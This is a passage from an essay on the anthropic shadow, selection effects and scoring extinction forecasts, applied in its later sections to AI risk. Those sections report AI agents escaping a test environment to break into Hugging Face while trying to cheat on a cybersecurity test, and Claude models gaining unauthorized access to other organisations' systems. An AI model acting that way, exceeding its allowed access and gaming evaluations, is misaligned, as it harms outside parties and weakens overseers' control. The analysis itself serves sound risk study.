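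Crisford tests this idea with a thought experiment about two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks a gun at random, pulls the trigger and survives, then must play again with either the same gun or the other one. If survival is no evidence about which gun is safer, the player has no reason to prefer either. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, because one of the two rounds must use the dangerous gun.

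Jonas Moss initially defended the idea in the comments on Crisford's post. He imagined someone who samples worlds until one with a blue sky turns up, then shows its history to a reader. The reader should ignore the color of the sky, because the method guaranteed that it would be blue. The correction for survivorship works in this case. If someone chose Jack's planet from the table above in the same way, the reader would have only the 39% and 10% to go on, and one past eruption would favor the higher chance by about 4 to 1. But as far as anyone knows, nothing sampled worlds until it found one with us in it. The discussion ended with an acknowledgment that it would be incoherent to treat survival as certain when learning about a gun and as uncertain when deciding whether to fire it again.

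### Reasoning about one's place among observers

The step from Jacob's dog to Jill is more open to dispute than the step from Jill to Jack, because a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people will ever live. Philosophers disagree about what people should infer from being in a world with many or few inhabitants, and the answer could affect what both Jack and Jill should believe.

Under the self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they were randomly chosen from the observers in their world. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, give the example of Alice, who was born in Wales and doesn't know whether Wales or the United States has more people. If she initially considers every split of their combined population equally likely, her birthplace should raise her probability that Wales is larger from 1/2 to 3/4.

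Under the self-indication assumption, people should also treat their own existence as evidence that there are many observers, because a world with more observers offers more chances to exist. They therefore give each possible world extra weight in proportion to its number of observers.

The difference matters when the size of the population is uncertain. Suppose Jacob thinks the world is equally likely to contain 10 people or 100, and doesn't yet know which person he is. Under self-sampling, he has a 1 in 10 chance of being any particular person in the small world and a 1 in 100 chance in the large one, so when he learns who he is, he favors the small world by 10 to 1. Under self-indication, he starts by giving the large world 10 times as much weight, so after learning who he is, he thinks the two are equally likely.

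The doomsday argument applies self-sampling to the future of humanity. If trillions of people will eventually live, we are among the earliest, which would be surprising for people picked at random. Our position would be less surprising if humanity ended soon, so the conclusion is that humanity will probably end sooner than other evidence suggests. People who adopt self-indication avoid this conclusion, but they have to favor theories in which the universe is full of observers, even before anyone has looked for those observers.

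Thomas does not rely on either assumption. He thinks that people in ordinary situations should match their beliefs to the chances they know. Someone who knows that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should be 50% confident that it will, whether or not the result will affect how many people later exist. This rule may have odd consequences for someone who has no idea who or where they are, but Thomas would rather accept those consequences than change everyday reasoning about coins to avoid them. He expects this part of the argument to be controversial.

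In the simplest cases, the dispute makes no difference. Suppose a Cold War is certain to happen, a billion people live before it, and another billion live after it unless it kills everyone. Human societies are either prone to nuclear war, with a 99% chance of extinction, or fairly resistant to it, with a 10% chance. Both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Someone then learns that they were born after the Cold War.

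Under self-sampling, the chance of being born after the war is half the chance that humanity survives, because half the people in a surviving world live after it. That gives 0.5% if societies are war-prone and 45% if they are resistant. Self-indication weights each case by the expected number of people born after the war, which is 10 million in the war-prone case and 900 million in the resistant case. Both calculations favor the resistant case by 90 to 1, so the probability that societies are war-prone falls from 50% to 1/91, or about 1.1%.

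Before learning when they were born, people using self-sampling would have given the war-prone case a probability of 50%. People using self-indication would have given it about 35%, because war-prone worlds contain fewer people on average. Learning that they live after the war removes this disagreement, since every world that remains possible contains two billion people. If the anthropic shadow were complete, learning that humanity had survived would leave the probability at 50%.

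### Many planets

Self-sampling can give a higher risk than self-indication when people still don't know how many observers there are. Trammell, in the discussion of Thomas's paper, considered a supervolcano that has either a 50% or a 10% chance of ending life each year, with each rate equally likely at the start. An observer then finds that it is year two. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, added a second planet with the same unknown rate. The table gives the probability that the rate is 50%, with Finnveden's example extended to a very large number of planets:

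| What might exist | Self-sampling | Self-indication |
|---|---|---|
| One planet, for at most two years | 36% | 36% |
| One planet, for at most three years | 40% | 36% |
| Two planets, for at most two years | 39% | 36% |
| Very many planets, for at most two years | 41% | 36% |
| The same, but sampling only from observers in year two | 50% | 36% |

In all but one of these results, survival lowers the probability of the higher rate. Most of the gap between the columns comes from the doomsday argument. On a single planet that lasts at most two years, an observer in year one who uses self-sampling should already give the higher rate a probability of 58%, because early observers make up a larger share of all observers in dangerous worlds. Reaching year two removes this effect. If there might be a third year or other inhabited planets, the number of observers stays uncertain and some of the effect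 remains.

Finnveden agrees that this does not distinguish Jack's case from Jill's. A Martian who used self-sampling would reach the same higher estimate, although no eruption on Earth could have prevented her existence. Finnveden adds that the difference between the two assumptions disappears if each planet's rate is independent of the others. It also becomes very small if a large population lives elsewhere and its size does not depend on what happened here.

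Self-sampling leaves the probability at 50% only when observers treat themselves as random members of a group that excludes everyone from year one. Philosophers call the group that observers imagine being drawn from their reference class. If there are enough planets, some observers will reach year two whether the rate is 10% or 50%, so those who treat themselves as drawn only from the survivors learn nothing about the rate from having survived.

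Crisford thinks this choice is too arbitrary to support the shadow. In a model with two years, it is easy to say which observers live at the same point in history. On real planets, the same point could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began, or 100,000 years after the first language. Crisford also cites *Anthropic Bias*, in which Bostrom rejected the doomsday argument because it depended too heavily on one reference class. Bostrom later co-wrote "Anthropic Shadow", which is open to the same objection.

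Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class should not affect any substantive conclusion, as long as the class is large enough for the question. For example, if Alice uses her birthplace to compare Wales with the United States, she can add people from the rest of Britain and North America to the class without changing what she can infer about the two countries. By this standard, a class that excludes everyone who lived before a danger seems too small for asking how likely people were to survive it.

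Scott Alexander, a blogger who had questioned Thomas's conclusion, distinguished two versions of the shadow after reading Crisford's post. He no longer found it plausible that the shadow follows from ordinary reasoning. The other version, that the shadow might be real if there are many planets and people accept a strange reference class, seemed to him no stranger than other puzzles in this field. Trammell replied that this version would probably require an assumption that nobody had defended and that had even odder consequences than the self-sampling or self-indication assumptions.

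### Evidence that arrives too late to use

Some defenders of the shadow make a narrower argument about games that end when the player loses. In one such game, a revolver has six chambers, and between one and five of them hold bullets. The player spins the cylinder before every shot, aims at an antique vase and pulls the trigger. An empty chamber pays $10, while a bullet destroys the vase and ends the game. The player can stop at any time and keep the vase.

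A Russian roulette player who is still alive has seen only empty chambers, so a player who should have stopped at the beginning never gets a warning in time to act on it. Defenders of the shadow conclude that players can't learn anything useful about the gun, and that humanity is in a similar position regarding extinction.

They are right about the missing warning. Survival in this game can only encourage the player to continue. But survival is still evidence about the gun, and it can affect decisions when players did not choose to start. Suppose the vase is worth $30 and each possible number of bullets is equally likely. Playing until the vase breaks has an expected payoff of $17.40, so the player should take the vase. If someone forces the player to fire five times and every chamber is empty, the gun probably holds only one or two bullets. The expected payoff from playing on is now about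 $40, so the player should continue. Natural hazards are much like this forced game, because nobody chose to face them.

In a variation on the game that represents near misses, three of the six chambers hold cartridges, but an unknown share of the cartridges are harmless blanks. Five empty chambers in a row give a player no reason to think blanks are rare, because the chance of that sequence is 1 in 32 whatever the share of blanks. Out of 3,200 players with only blanks and 3,200 with only live rounds, 100 from each group will see it. A player who concluded that blanks are rare, because survivors with many blanks would usually have fired one by now, would be repeating the mistake about Jack. A player who fires several blanks, however, has good evidence that they are common.

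Will Howard raised a related objection in the discussion of Thomas's paper and then withdrew it. In Howard's game, Jack dies if he draws a red ball from a jar. Every Jack who survives has seen no red balls, so after many draws he will think the jar is safe. Howard initially thought this would make Jack too willing to draw again. After simulating the game, he became convinced that ordinary updating was still Jack's best strategy. Jacks with dangerous jars do misjudge them, but few live long enough to make the choice.

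The same conclusion follows if people choose their forecasting rules before the danger begins. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to land tails every time, and the first head kills the forecaster. Before each flip, the forecaster states the chance of heads. A charity receives more money for a better Brier score, even if the forecaster dies. Imagine 256 forecasters with each type of coin. After seven flips, all 256 with the always-tails coin are alive, along with two with a fair coin. On average, one of these 258 people will see heads on the next flip.

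A forecaster who cares about the charity should therefore plan to say 1 in 258 at that point. Someone who treated survival as no evidence would still say 1 in 4, and the charity would receive less on average. The charity gets its money whether or not the forecaster survives. Forecasters who receive their score only if they survive have a different incentive, but the same evidence about the coin.

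### What remains of the shadow

Alexander asked how Thomas's conclusion fits with the usual explanation of why Earth is so suitable for life. Even if 99.9% of planets can't support life, it is no surprise that we live on one that can, because nobody could live on the others. Our existence therefore leads us to overestimate how common such planets are. Alexander wondered why it wouldn't also lead us to underestimate how common disasters are.

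Trammell answered that both kinds of evidence point the same way. Our long survival suggests that Earth is a good place for life, with a suitable atmosphere and few supervolcanoes that could end it. We shouldn't infer from this that other planets are equally safe, so people who study planets in general have to allow for a selection effect. But someone forecasting a disaster on Earth needs to know the risk on Earth.

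This distinction works best when each planet has its own level of risk. If the danger comes from the laws of physics, as vacuum decay would, the rate is the same everywhere, and what people can infer from their survival may depend on how many observers exist and on their reference class. Vacuum decay is probably the hazard for which the anthropic shadow is hardest to dismiss.

Astrobiologists have a parallel dispute about how easily life begins. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that we can't infer this from life on Earth, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where life had begun. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) applies similar reasoning to how soon life appeared on Earth. If some later steps toward intelligence usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, observers will exist only where the necessary steps happened unusually early. Life's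 early start on Earth could then be a selection effect rather than a measure of how quickly life usually begins.

*The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) takes the opposite view. It argues that before life began, Earth was no different from other planets like it, so it can be treated as typical. Judged from that earlier point, the appearance of life favors, by more than 10 to 1, the hypothesis that life begins quickly. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) accepts that life on Earth is informative on this approach, but cautions that one case supports only a limited inference.

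The origin of life on Earth resembles the case of David's centenarians, but it isn't obvious which version fits. Nobody was around to choose Earth as an example before life began, and we study it because life did begin here. Human survival in recent history is simpler. People existed before the Cold War and could have asked whether their planet would survive it, much as David could choose his group while its members were young.

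The intuition behind the shadow is hard to apply consistently. *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox* (2026) denies that we can draw "any meaningful deductions" about the odds from the fact that life on Earth advanced to intelligence without going extinct. Yet it then infers from survival itself, treating total extinction as unlikely, with a probability of 0.1, because life has proved resilient through several mass extinctions.

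A more practical reason to be cautious about a safe history is that it may be too short to prove much. In *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, Dynomight (2024) compares two players who each survive one pull of a trigger. One knew that the gun was either full or empty, so survival proves that it is empty. The other knew that exactly half the chambers held bullets, so survival reveals nothing about the gun. Both players would have died if the gun had fired, so the difference in what survival shows must come from what each believed beforehand.

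Dynomight then imagines someone in 1962 who puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year, based on a 4% annual chance of a crisis as severe as the one over Cuba and a 25% chance that such a crisis leads to war. Even if that estimate is correct, 62 years without nuclear war is more likely than not. Those 62 years lower the estimate to about 0.64% for someone who began with a wide range of plausible risks averaging 1%, but only to 0.99% for someone who was already nearly certain that the risk was 1%.

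These calculations are consistent with a sensible version of the remark that people who had died wouldn't be here to talk about it. Dynomight gives the example of someone who takes up juggling chainsaws while climbing without a rope, has no accidents for a few months and declares the hobby safe. A skeptical friend can accept that those months are evidence of safety but still think the evidence is far too weak to outweigh everything else people know about chainsaws.

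## What it shows about AI risk that no catastrophe has happened yet

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Four years later, AI systems are far more capable, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the forecasts describe. Our survival is evidence about the forecasts, for the reasons Thomas gave, and how much it counts against a forecaster depends on how much risk that forecaster placed in those four years. So it is a mistake to conclude, as some people do, either that the doom forecasts have failed or that our survival proves nothing because we could not have observed anything else.

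At the end of 2022, four hypothetical forecasters published their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. Ann gave it a 0.1% chance by 2100 and Ben gave it 20%, and both spread the risk evenly over the 78 years. Carla gave it 10% every year. Dev agreed with Ben's 20% but expected all the danger to come from systems nobody has built yet.

| Forecaster | Chance of surviving to the end of 2026 | How far survival favors Ann's forecast |
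|---|---|---|
| Ann (0.1% by 2100) | 99.995% | – |
| Ben (20% by 2100) | 98.97% | 1.01 to 1 |
| Carla (10% a year) | 65.6% | 1.52 to 1 |
| Dev (20%, from later systems only) | 100% | not at all |

Someone who trusted all four forecasts equally in 2022 should now give Carla's a weight of 18% and each of the others about 27%. Survival so far is some evidence against Carla's forecast, but not enough to say that it has failed. It would take another 24 years of survival for the odds against it to reach 20 to 1. If a forecaster had given extinction a 50% chance each year, the odds against that forecast would be 16 to 1 after only four years, and anyone who called extinction by 2026 certain was wrong.

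Ben's forecast is closer to the ones that well-known researchers publish, and survival is weak evidence against it. Even survival to 2100 would favor Ann's forecast over Ben's by only 1.25 to 1.

Dev has lost nothing, which is fair if Dev said in 2022 what kind of system would start the danger, because time without a catastrophe then counts against the forecast once such systems exist. A forecaster who moves the starting point with every new release deserves no credit for not losing, since the absence of a catastrophe can never count against that forecast.

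### Why a clean record says little about the next system

If an event has not occurred in *n* comparable trials, the 95% upper bound on *p*, its chance per trial, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The probability of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is roughly −ln(0.05)/*n*, or 2.996/*n*. For example, a surgeon with a true death rate above 3% for one kind of operation would have less than a 5% chance of doing 100 of them without a death.

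The shortcut is inaccurate with only four trials, one for each year since ChatGPT. The full formula gives an upper bound of 53% a year, which rules out almost no one's forecast.

Counting something more numerous than years doesn't help. A billion chatbot conversations without a catastrophe would put the bound at three in a billion per conversation, but people will go on to have billions more. Whatever the unit, *n* trials without a catastrophe leave open a chance of up to 95% that one will happen in the next *n*.

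The rule also requires the trials to be comparable. Operations are much alike, but each generation of AI systems can do things the last could not. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents test results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and concludes that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast and getting harder to measure.

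A period without a catastrophe can be almost as likely when the annual risk is growing as when it is constant. Compare an annual risk that stays at 0.1% with one that starts at 0.1% and doubles every year as systems improve. Four years without a catastrophe are only 1.01 times as likely under the constant risk as under the doubling risk. Yet over the following six years, the chance of catastrophe is 0.6% under the constant risk and 72% under the doubling risk. The doubling is arbitrary, but any risk that starts small and grows quickly gives a similar result.

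The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence of safety because the hazard keeps changing, and this would be true even if observers were certain to survive one. An engineer who watches four cars cross a new bridge learns little about whether it will hold a loaded truck, even though the engineer is standing on the bank and would live to see it fall. People who say that survival proves nothing about AI risk, because we can't observe our own extinction, are close to right but have a bad argument. If that argument were sound, no amount of survival could reassure us. In fact, many years alongside systems as capable as the ones people fear would be good evidence of safety.

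### What has kept AI safe so far

How far a safe record carries over to later systems depends on why the earlier ones were safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models up to July 15, argues partly from a clean record that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is unlikely in its current models, given experience with earlier ones. Misalignment here means goals or behavior in a model that conflict with what its developers intended. Anthropic lists among the argument's limitations the possibility that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale". The company had rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings "very low" in its previous report, in February, and raised the rating to "low" in this one, although no catastrophe had happened in between.

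METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

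If alignment training kept these models safe, there is some reason to expect later models with the same kind of training to be safe too. If the models were safe because they weren't able to cause a catastrophe, they will lose that protection as they improve. Both explanations predict four years without a catastrophe, so we can't use that record to determine which is correct. Researchers have to examine the models themselves, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not think Anthropic had done so thoroughly enough to determine the answer.

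The protection may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examines the danger that AI will speed up AI research. It agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

### What survivors can count

Catastrophes usually need several things to go wrong, and sometimes only a few of them do. People survive these near misses and can count them, even if nobody would survive the full catastrophe. Multiplying the number of near misses per year by the chance that one becomes a catastrophe then gives an estimate of the annual risk, as Dynomight did for nuclear war.

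There were several false alarms of nuclear attack during the Cold War. In November 1979 a training program caused American air defense computers to display a massive Soviet missile attack. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system indicated American launches, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false. Some people think such episodes show that only luck prevented a nuclear war, while others think they show that the checks worked, because each time somebody looked for confirmation and didn't find it.

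The same history of false alarms should raise some people's estimates of the risk and lower others', depending on what they believed beforehand. Suppose Eva expected one serious false alarm a century, with a 10% chance that it would lead to war, for a risk of 0.1% a year. She then learns that there were ten in 45 years and that none led to war. False alarms are about 22 times as frequent as she thought, but also less dangerous. If her 10% carried the weight of one war in ten earlier cases, her estimate of the chance that an alarm leads to war falls to one in twenty. Together these changes raise her estimate of the risk to about 1.1% a year. Frank already knew how common false alarms were but shared Eva's 10%, so he began at 2.2% a year. He learns only that none of the ten led to war, which lowers his estimate to 1.1%.

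The calculation works only if the near miss began as the catastrophe would begin and stopped at a barrier that will still be there next time. An officer who doubts a warning in a calm month might believe the same warning during a crisis, so false alarms in calm months are weak evidence of what would happen in a crisis, when false alarms matter most. Knowing how many chances there were for something to go wrong also helps.

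Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much this last number matters. In July the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. In August it found a fourth case, which dated from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious.

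The first search gives one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the last gives one per 120 million. The first rate is the better guide to what these models do when a test accidentally connects them to the internet, since fewer than 2% of the 481 million transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. Even the four incidents may be less informative than they seem, because they all came from tests that the same outside partner had built. In each test, Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

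That error led to a dispute about what the incidents have in common with worse ones. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic for a letter telling Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked back the letter, and Dario Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the matter better. Fixing the configuration error removes most of the danger if that error is what matters, but if the model's conduct is what matters, the incidents are a sample of how it may behave wherever it has access to real systems.

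### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-known near miss so far came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, the agents were trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test by searching Hugging Face's servers, where the answers might be stored. METR later investigated and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

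People with opposite views of AI risk each took this event as support. Longer Ramblings' *We have been warned* called it "such an obvious warning shot". It objected to the praise OpenAI received for disclosing the event, because the company believes the technology could cause human extinction. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* concluded more narrowly that powerful AI systems are hard to contain.

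Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) described the hack as a warning to the people who defend hospitals, utilities and financial firms from hackers. Much of the industry seems to have agreed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reported that Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to share open security tools.

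Some people doubted that there was much to be warned about. The security expert Marcus Hutchins, quoted in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, thought OpenAI's announcement was public relations. Willison (2026), in *The first known runaway AI agent*, relayed a more technical argument from the writer Martin Alderson that Hugging Face is much more exposed than most targets because it runs untrusted models and code from outsiders in a great many places, so a successful attack on it is weaker evidence of what the agents could do elsewhere. But a later column, Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, suggested that people should perhaps listen to the AI industry's calls for a slowdown.

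These readings concern different hypotheses, so they conflict less than they appear to. The break-in is strong evidence that agents will sometimes cross legal and technical boundaries to complete a task, and that a leading developer can fail to contain them. The skeptics' point about an exposed target doesn't weaken either conclusion much. The break-in is far weaker evidence that an AI system would try to take control from humans, since these agents were seeking information about a test. A takeover would also have to succeed after people noticed it and tried to stop it, and the break-in did not get that far.

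To calculate a likelihood ratio, we need to know how strongly each side expected an incident like this. If pessimists had given it a 90% chance of happening by now and optimists 60%, it would favor the pessimists by 1.5 to 1, about as much as four years of survival favored Ann's forecast over Carla's. If both sides had thought it equally likely, it should not change anyone's mind about which side is right, however frightening it was. Few people wrote down such odds in advance, so each side can now say it expected the incident.

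We only know about the near misses that somebody noticed and reported. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* argues that we were lucky to learn of the break-in, partly because Hugging Face went public and OpenAI probably felt forced to disclose it. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months. This is an ordinary selection effect that better logging and mandatory reporting could reduce.

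### Arguments that we are bound to survive

Some people instead use observation selection effects to predict what will happen next. In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, the blogger akarlin (2025) applies the anthropic shadow to the future of AI. The essay relies on the strong self-sampling assumption, which applies self-sampling to moments of experience, past and future, rather than to people. akarlin argues that civilizations that survive the arrival of advanced AI will contain vast numbers of these moments, including memories and simulations of their own past, so we are probably living in the early history of a world that survives.

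If advanced AI is also close, dangerous and hard to align, akarlin argues, something has to delay it. So akarlin takes seriously the possibility that the early 2030s or the years before them will bring a "Rollback", a disaster that falls short of extinction but sets AI back by years or decades. The leading candidates are a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of advanced chips, and an act of bioterrorism that people blame on AI. A conventional war might delay AI by about five years, and a nuclear one by several decades.

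The original argument was that danger is underestimated, but akarlin thinks future observers make our extinction unlikely and lesser disasters more likely. For the sake of the hypothesis, akarlin treats the underlying assumption as valid, but admits that it may be false, in which case "we could just build AGI and banally die soon afterwards".

A commenter called Ape in the coat agreed with that last possibility and called the rest belief in magic under a new name, arguing that saying observers protect civilization from extinction is no better than saying God does. Another commenter, avturchin, called it an "anthropic miracle" that no asteroid, volcano or change of climate had ended life on Earth in 4 billion years. Ape in the coat replied that selection effects explained this no better than divine intervention would. That reply goes too far. Selection does explain why observers find such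 a history, though it doesn't make the next danger any smaller.

The objection from avturchin is more damaging because it holds even if akarlin's assumption is true. A war could matter in this way only if many more observers lived after it than before it, all without advanced AI. A five-year delay is far too short for that. avturchin estimates that it would take about 1,000 years at roughly our present level of civilization.

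A simpler problem is that someone alive in 2026 is no more likely to be in a history that survives just because trillions of people live later in it. If 100 versions of history are identical up to 2026 and half of them end in 2030, each contains the same eight billion people in 2026. Someone alive then who might be in any of them has a 50% chance of being in a doomed one. The essay's argument avoids this problem only if surviving civilizations create so many simulations of our time that most of the people who seem to be living in 2026 are inside one. Nobody knows whether they would, and akarlin raises the question of whether simulated people would be conscious.

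Even a war over Taiwan would be poor evidence for the theory. On ordinary grounds, akarlin puts the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2050 at between 10% and 50%. If the shadow made such a war certain, the war would be 2 to 10 times as likely with the shadow as without it, which is weak support for an idea that starts out so improbable.

A related argument draws on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Believers in quantum immortality add that people can only experience branches in which they are alive, so they should expect to keep surviving whatever happens. On this view, we will always find ourselves in a branch where AI did not kill us.

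A run of lucky escapes is weak evidence for quantum immortality. If 1,024 people each play ten rounds of Russian roulette with a half-loaded gun, one will survive on average, and may well feel protected. But we should expect one survivor whether or not quantum immortality is true, and that person's chance of dying in the eleventh round is still one half. By the same reasoning, someone who has never won a lottery could claim that a law of nature keeps them out of the branches where they win.

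The many-worlds interpretation would not make a dangerous AI system any safer to release either. If the system has a 20% chance of killing everyone, then on this interpretation it kills everyone in a fifth of the branches by weight. The people in those branches are as real as the survivors, and whoever decides on the release has as much reason to care about them as if there were only one world.

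## Scoring a forecast when only "no" can be recorded

Survivors can learn from having survived, but the forecasts they read may not be honest. An extinction forecast can only be scored if the answer is "no", so a forecaster who wants a good score has an incentive to report a lower probability than they believe.

### Why zero always scores best

Grace believes that humans have a 10% chance of going extinct by 2036, and a forecasting site scores her with the Brier rule. Let *p* be the probability she believes and *r* the probability she reports. If people survive, her penalty is *r*². If they don't, she pays no penalty, because there is no site. The penalty she should expect is therefore

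(1 − *p*) × *r*²

Her penalty averages 0.009 if she honestly reports 10%, 0.00009 if she reports 1%, and zero if she reports zero. Her belief affects the average only through the factor 1 − *p*, which shrinks the penalty for every possible report in the same proportion, so she would still do best to report zero even if she thought extinction 90% likely.

A different formula won't fix this. Write *S*(*r*, no) for the score that a report of *r* earns after a "no". Under any rule, Grace expects

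(1 − *p*) × *S*(*r*, no)

A forecaster who can be scored only after a "no" does best to report whichever probability scores highest in that case, whether she thinks extinction almost certain or nearly impossible. Under the Brier and logarithmic rules, that probability is zero. A rule could remove this incentive only by giving every report the same score, and it would then not reward accuracy. So no scoring rule that distinguishes between reports is proper on an extinction question.

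In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring pushes these estimates up. Because the logarithmic penalty for a mistaken zero is infinite, they think an unsure forecaster should choose a number near the top of the plausible range. That penalty can't apply to extinction, and even for ordinary rare events the rule doesn't reward exaggeration. Someone who thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right figure believes the event has a 5.05% chance, the average of the two, and should report that under either rule, even though it is about 50 times the lower figure and about half the higher one.

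### When somebody might be left to keep score

Some catastrophes might leave a few people able to check old forecasts. Let *q* be the chance that somebody scores the forecast after a "yes". Grace's expected Brier penalty is then

*pq*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²

which is smallest when

*r* = *pq* / (1 − *p* + *pq*)

The best report is the same under the logarithmic rule. If Grace believes the probability is 10% and thinks there is a one in ten chance that anyone would score a "yes", her best report is 0.01/0.91, or 1.1%.

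The bottom of the fraction is the chance that Grace gets a score at all, and the top is the chance that she gets one after a "yes". Her best report is therefore the probability of extinction among only those worlds where somebody keeps score. The table shows how far this falls below what a forecaster believes:

| Believed probability | *q* = 1 | *q* = 0.5 | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.01 | *q* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
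| 1% | 1% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.01% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% | 0% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 47% | 8.3% | 0% |

A forecaster who wants the best score multiplies the odds they believe by *q*, so Grace's 1 to 9 becomes 1 to 90. If all forecasters did this with the same known *q*, readers could divide by *q* to recover what they believed. But nobody knows which forecasters are adjusting their odds this way, or what chance each of them gives to being scored after a catastrophe. If *q* is zero, everyone reports zero whatever they believe, so readers can't recover their beliefs.

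Ćirković and colleagues used the same formula for the anthropic shadow. Thomas showed that it doesn't give survivors a reason to raise their estimates, but it correctly describes the forecaster's incentive. A forecaster who wants to maximize a score can ignore the worlds that end, even though a risk estimate has to count them.

The formula also follows from a more general result that Gneiting and Ranjan showed in 2011, as Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues explain in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). Multiplying a proper rule's score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes the rule improper. The forecaster then does best by multiplying their probability for each outcome by that outcome's weight and rescaling the results to add up to one. With a weight of 1 for "no" and *q* for "yes", this gives Grace's best report.

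Lerch and colleagues were worried about the opposite filter. The public often checks forecasts only after something terrible has happened, which rewards forecasters who always predict calamity. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, although a higher court later cleared the scientists. In a simulation of 10,000 cases, Lerch and colleagues compared a forecaster who made the best use of the available information with an "extremist" who always forecast a value 2.5 units too high. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all the cases, but smaller over the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

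A scoring site could give Grace a reason to lower her forecast of extinction, while the press could also give her a reason to raise her forecast of any disaster that journalists would survive. If people always look up her forecast after a disaster but only one time in ten when nothing happens, and she believes the risk is 10%, she does best by reporting 53%.

### What a run of "no"s is worth

Readers can still use the scores as evidence about whom to believe. Hugo gives extinction by 2036 a probability of 0.1%, so a "no" favors his forecast over Grace's by 1.11 to 1.

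The difference between any two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, as it was for Ruth and Omar. No test separates two fully specified hypotheses better than one based on this ratio. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, a test based on the logarithmic score came close to that limit.

The chance *q* that anyone keeps score after a "yes" does not affect this comparison. The probability of recording a "no" does not depend on *q*. If survivors recorded a "yes", *q* would multiply the probability of that record by the same amount under both forecasts, so the evidence would still favor Grace's forecast by 100 to 1.

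One "no" is weak evidence, but it can accumulate. Suppose that Grace and Hugo give 10% and 0.1% for every year instead of for the decade. Out of 1,000 worlds where Grace is right, 122 will last 20 years. Out of 1,000 where Hugo is right, 980 will. Someone who finds themselves in a surviving world, and who trusted both forecasts equally at the start, should now favor Hugo's by about 8 to 1. The table compares them with two other forecasters after the same 20 years:

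| Yearly forecast | Average Brier score | Total logarithmic penalty | How far the record favors a forecast of 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.1% (Hugo) | 0.000001 | 0.02 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 1.22 to 1 |
| 10% (Grace) | 0.01 | 2.11 | 8.2 to 1 |

The order of this table was predictable before the first year began, because the lower forecast always scores better as long as people survive to compare them. Ranking first is therefore no sign of skill. The last column fairly measures the evidence from 20 years of survival, and by that measure the forecaster who said zero has hardly any advantage over the one who said 1%.

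Brier scores greatly exaggerate the differences. Grace's average is 10,000 times Hugo's, although the evidence against her forecast is only 8 to 1. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) explains that the Brier rule depends on the absolute difference between two forecasts and the logarithmic rule on the relative difference, which usually makes the logarithmic rule better at distinguishing very small probabilities. But nearly all of that advantage comes from cases where the event happens. Forecasts of 0.1% and 0.01% differ by 2.3 points on the logarithmic scale after a "yes", but by only 0.0009 after a "no".

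All of this evidence concerns the numbers forecasters reported. If Grace had believed 10% and reported zero, she would have tied for first place, and anyone who inferred her views from her record would have been wrong.

### Calibration charts and leaderboards

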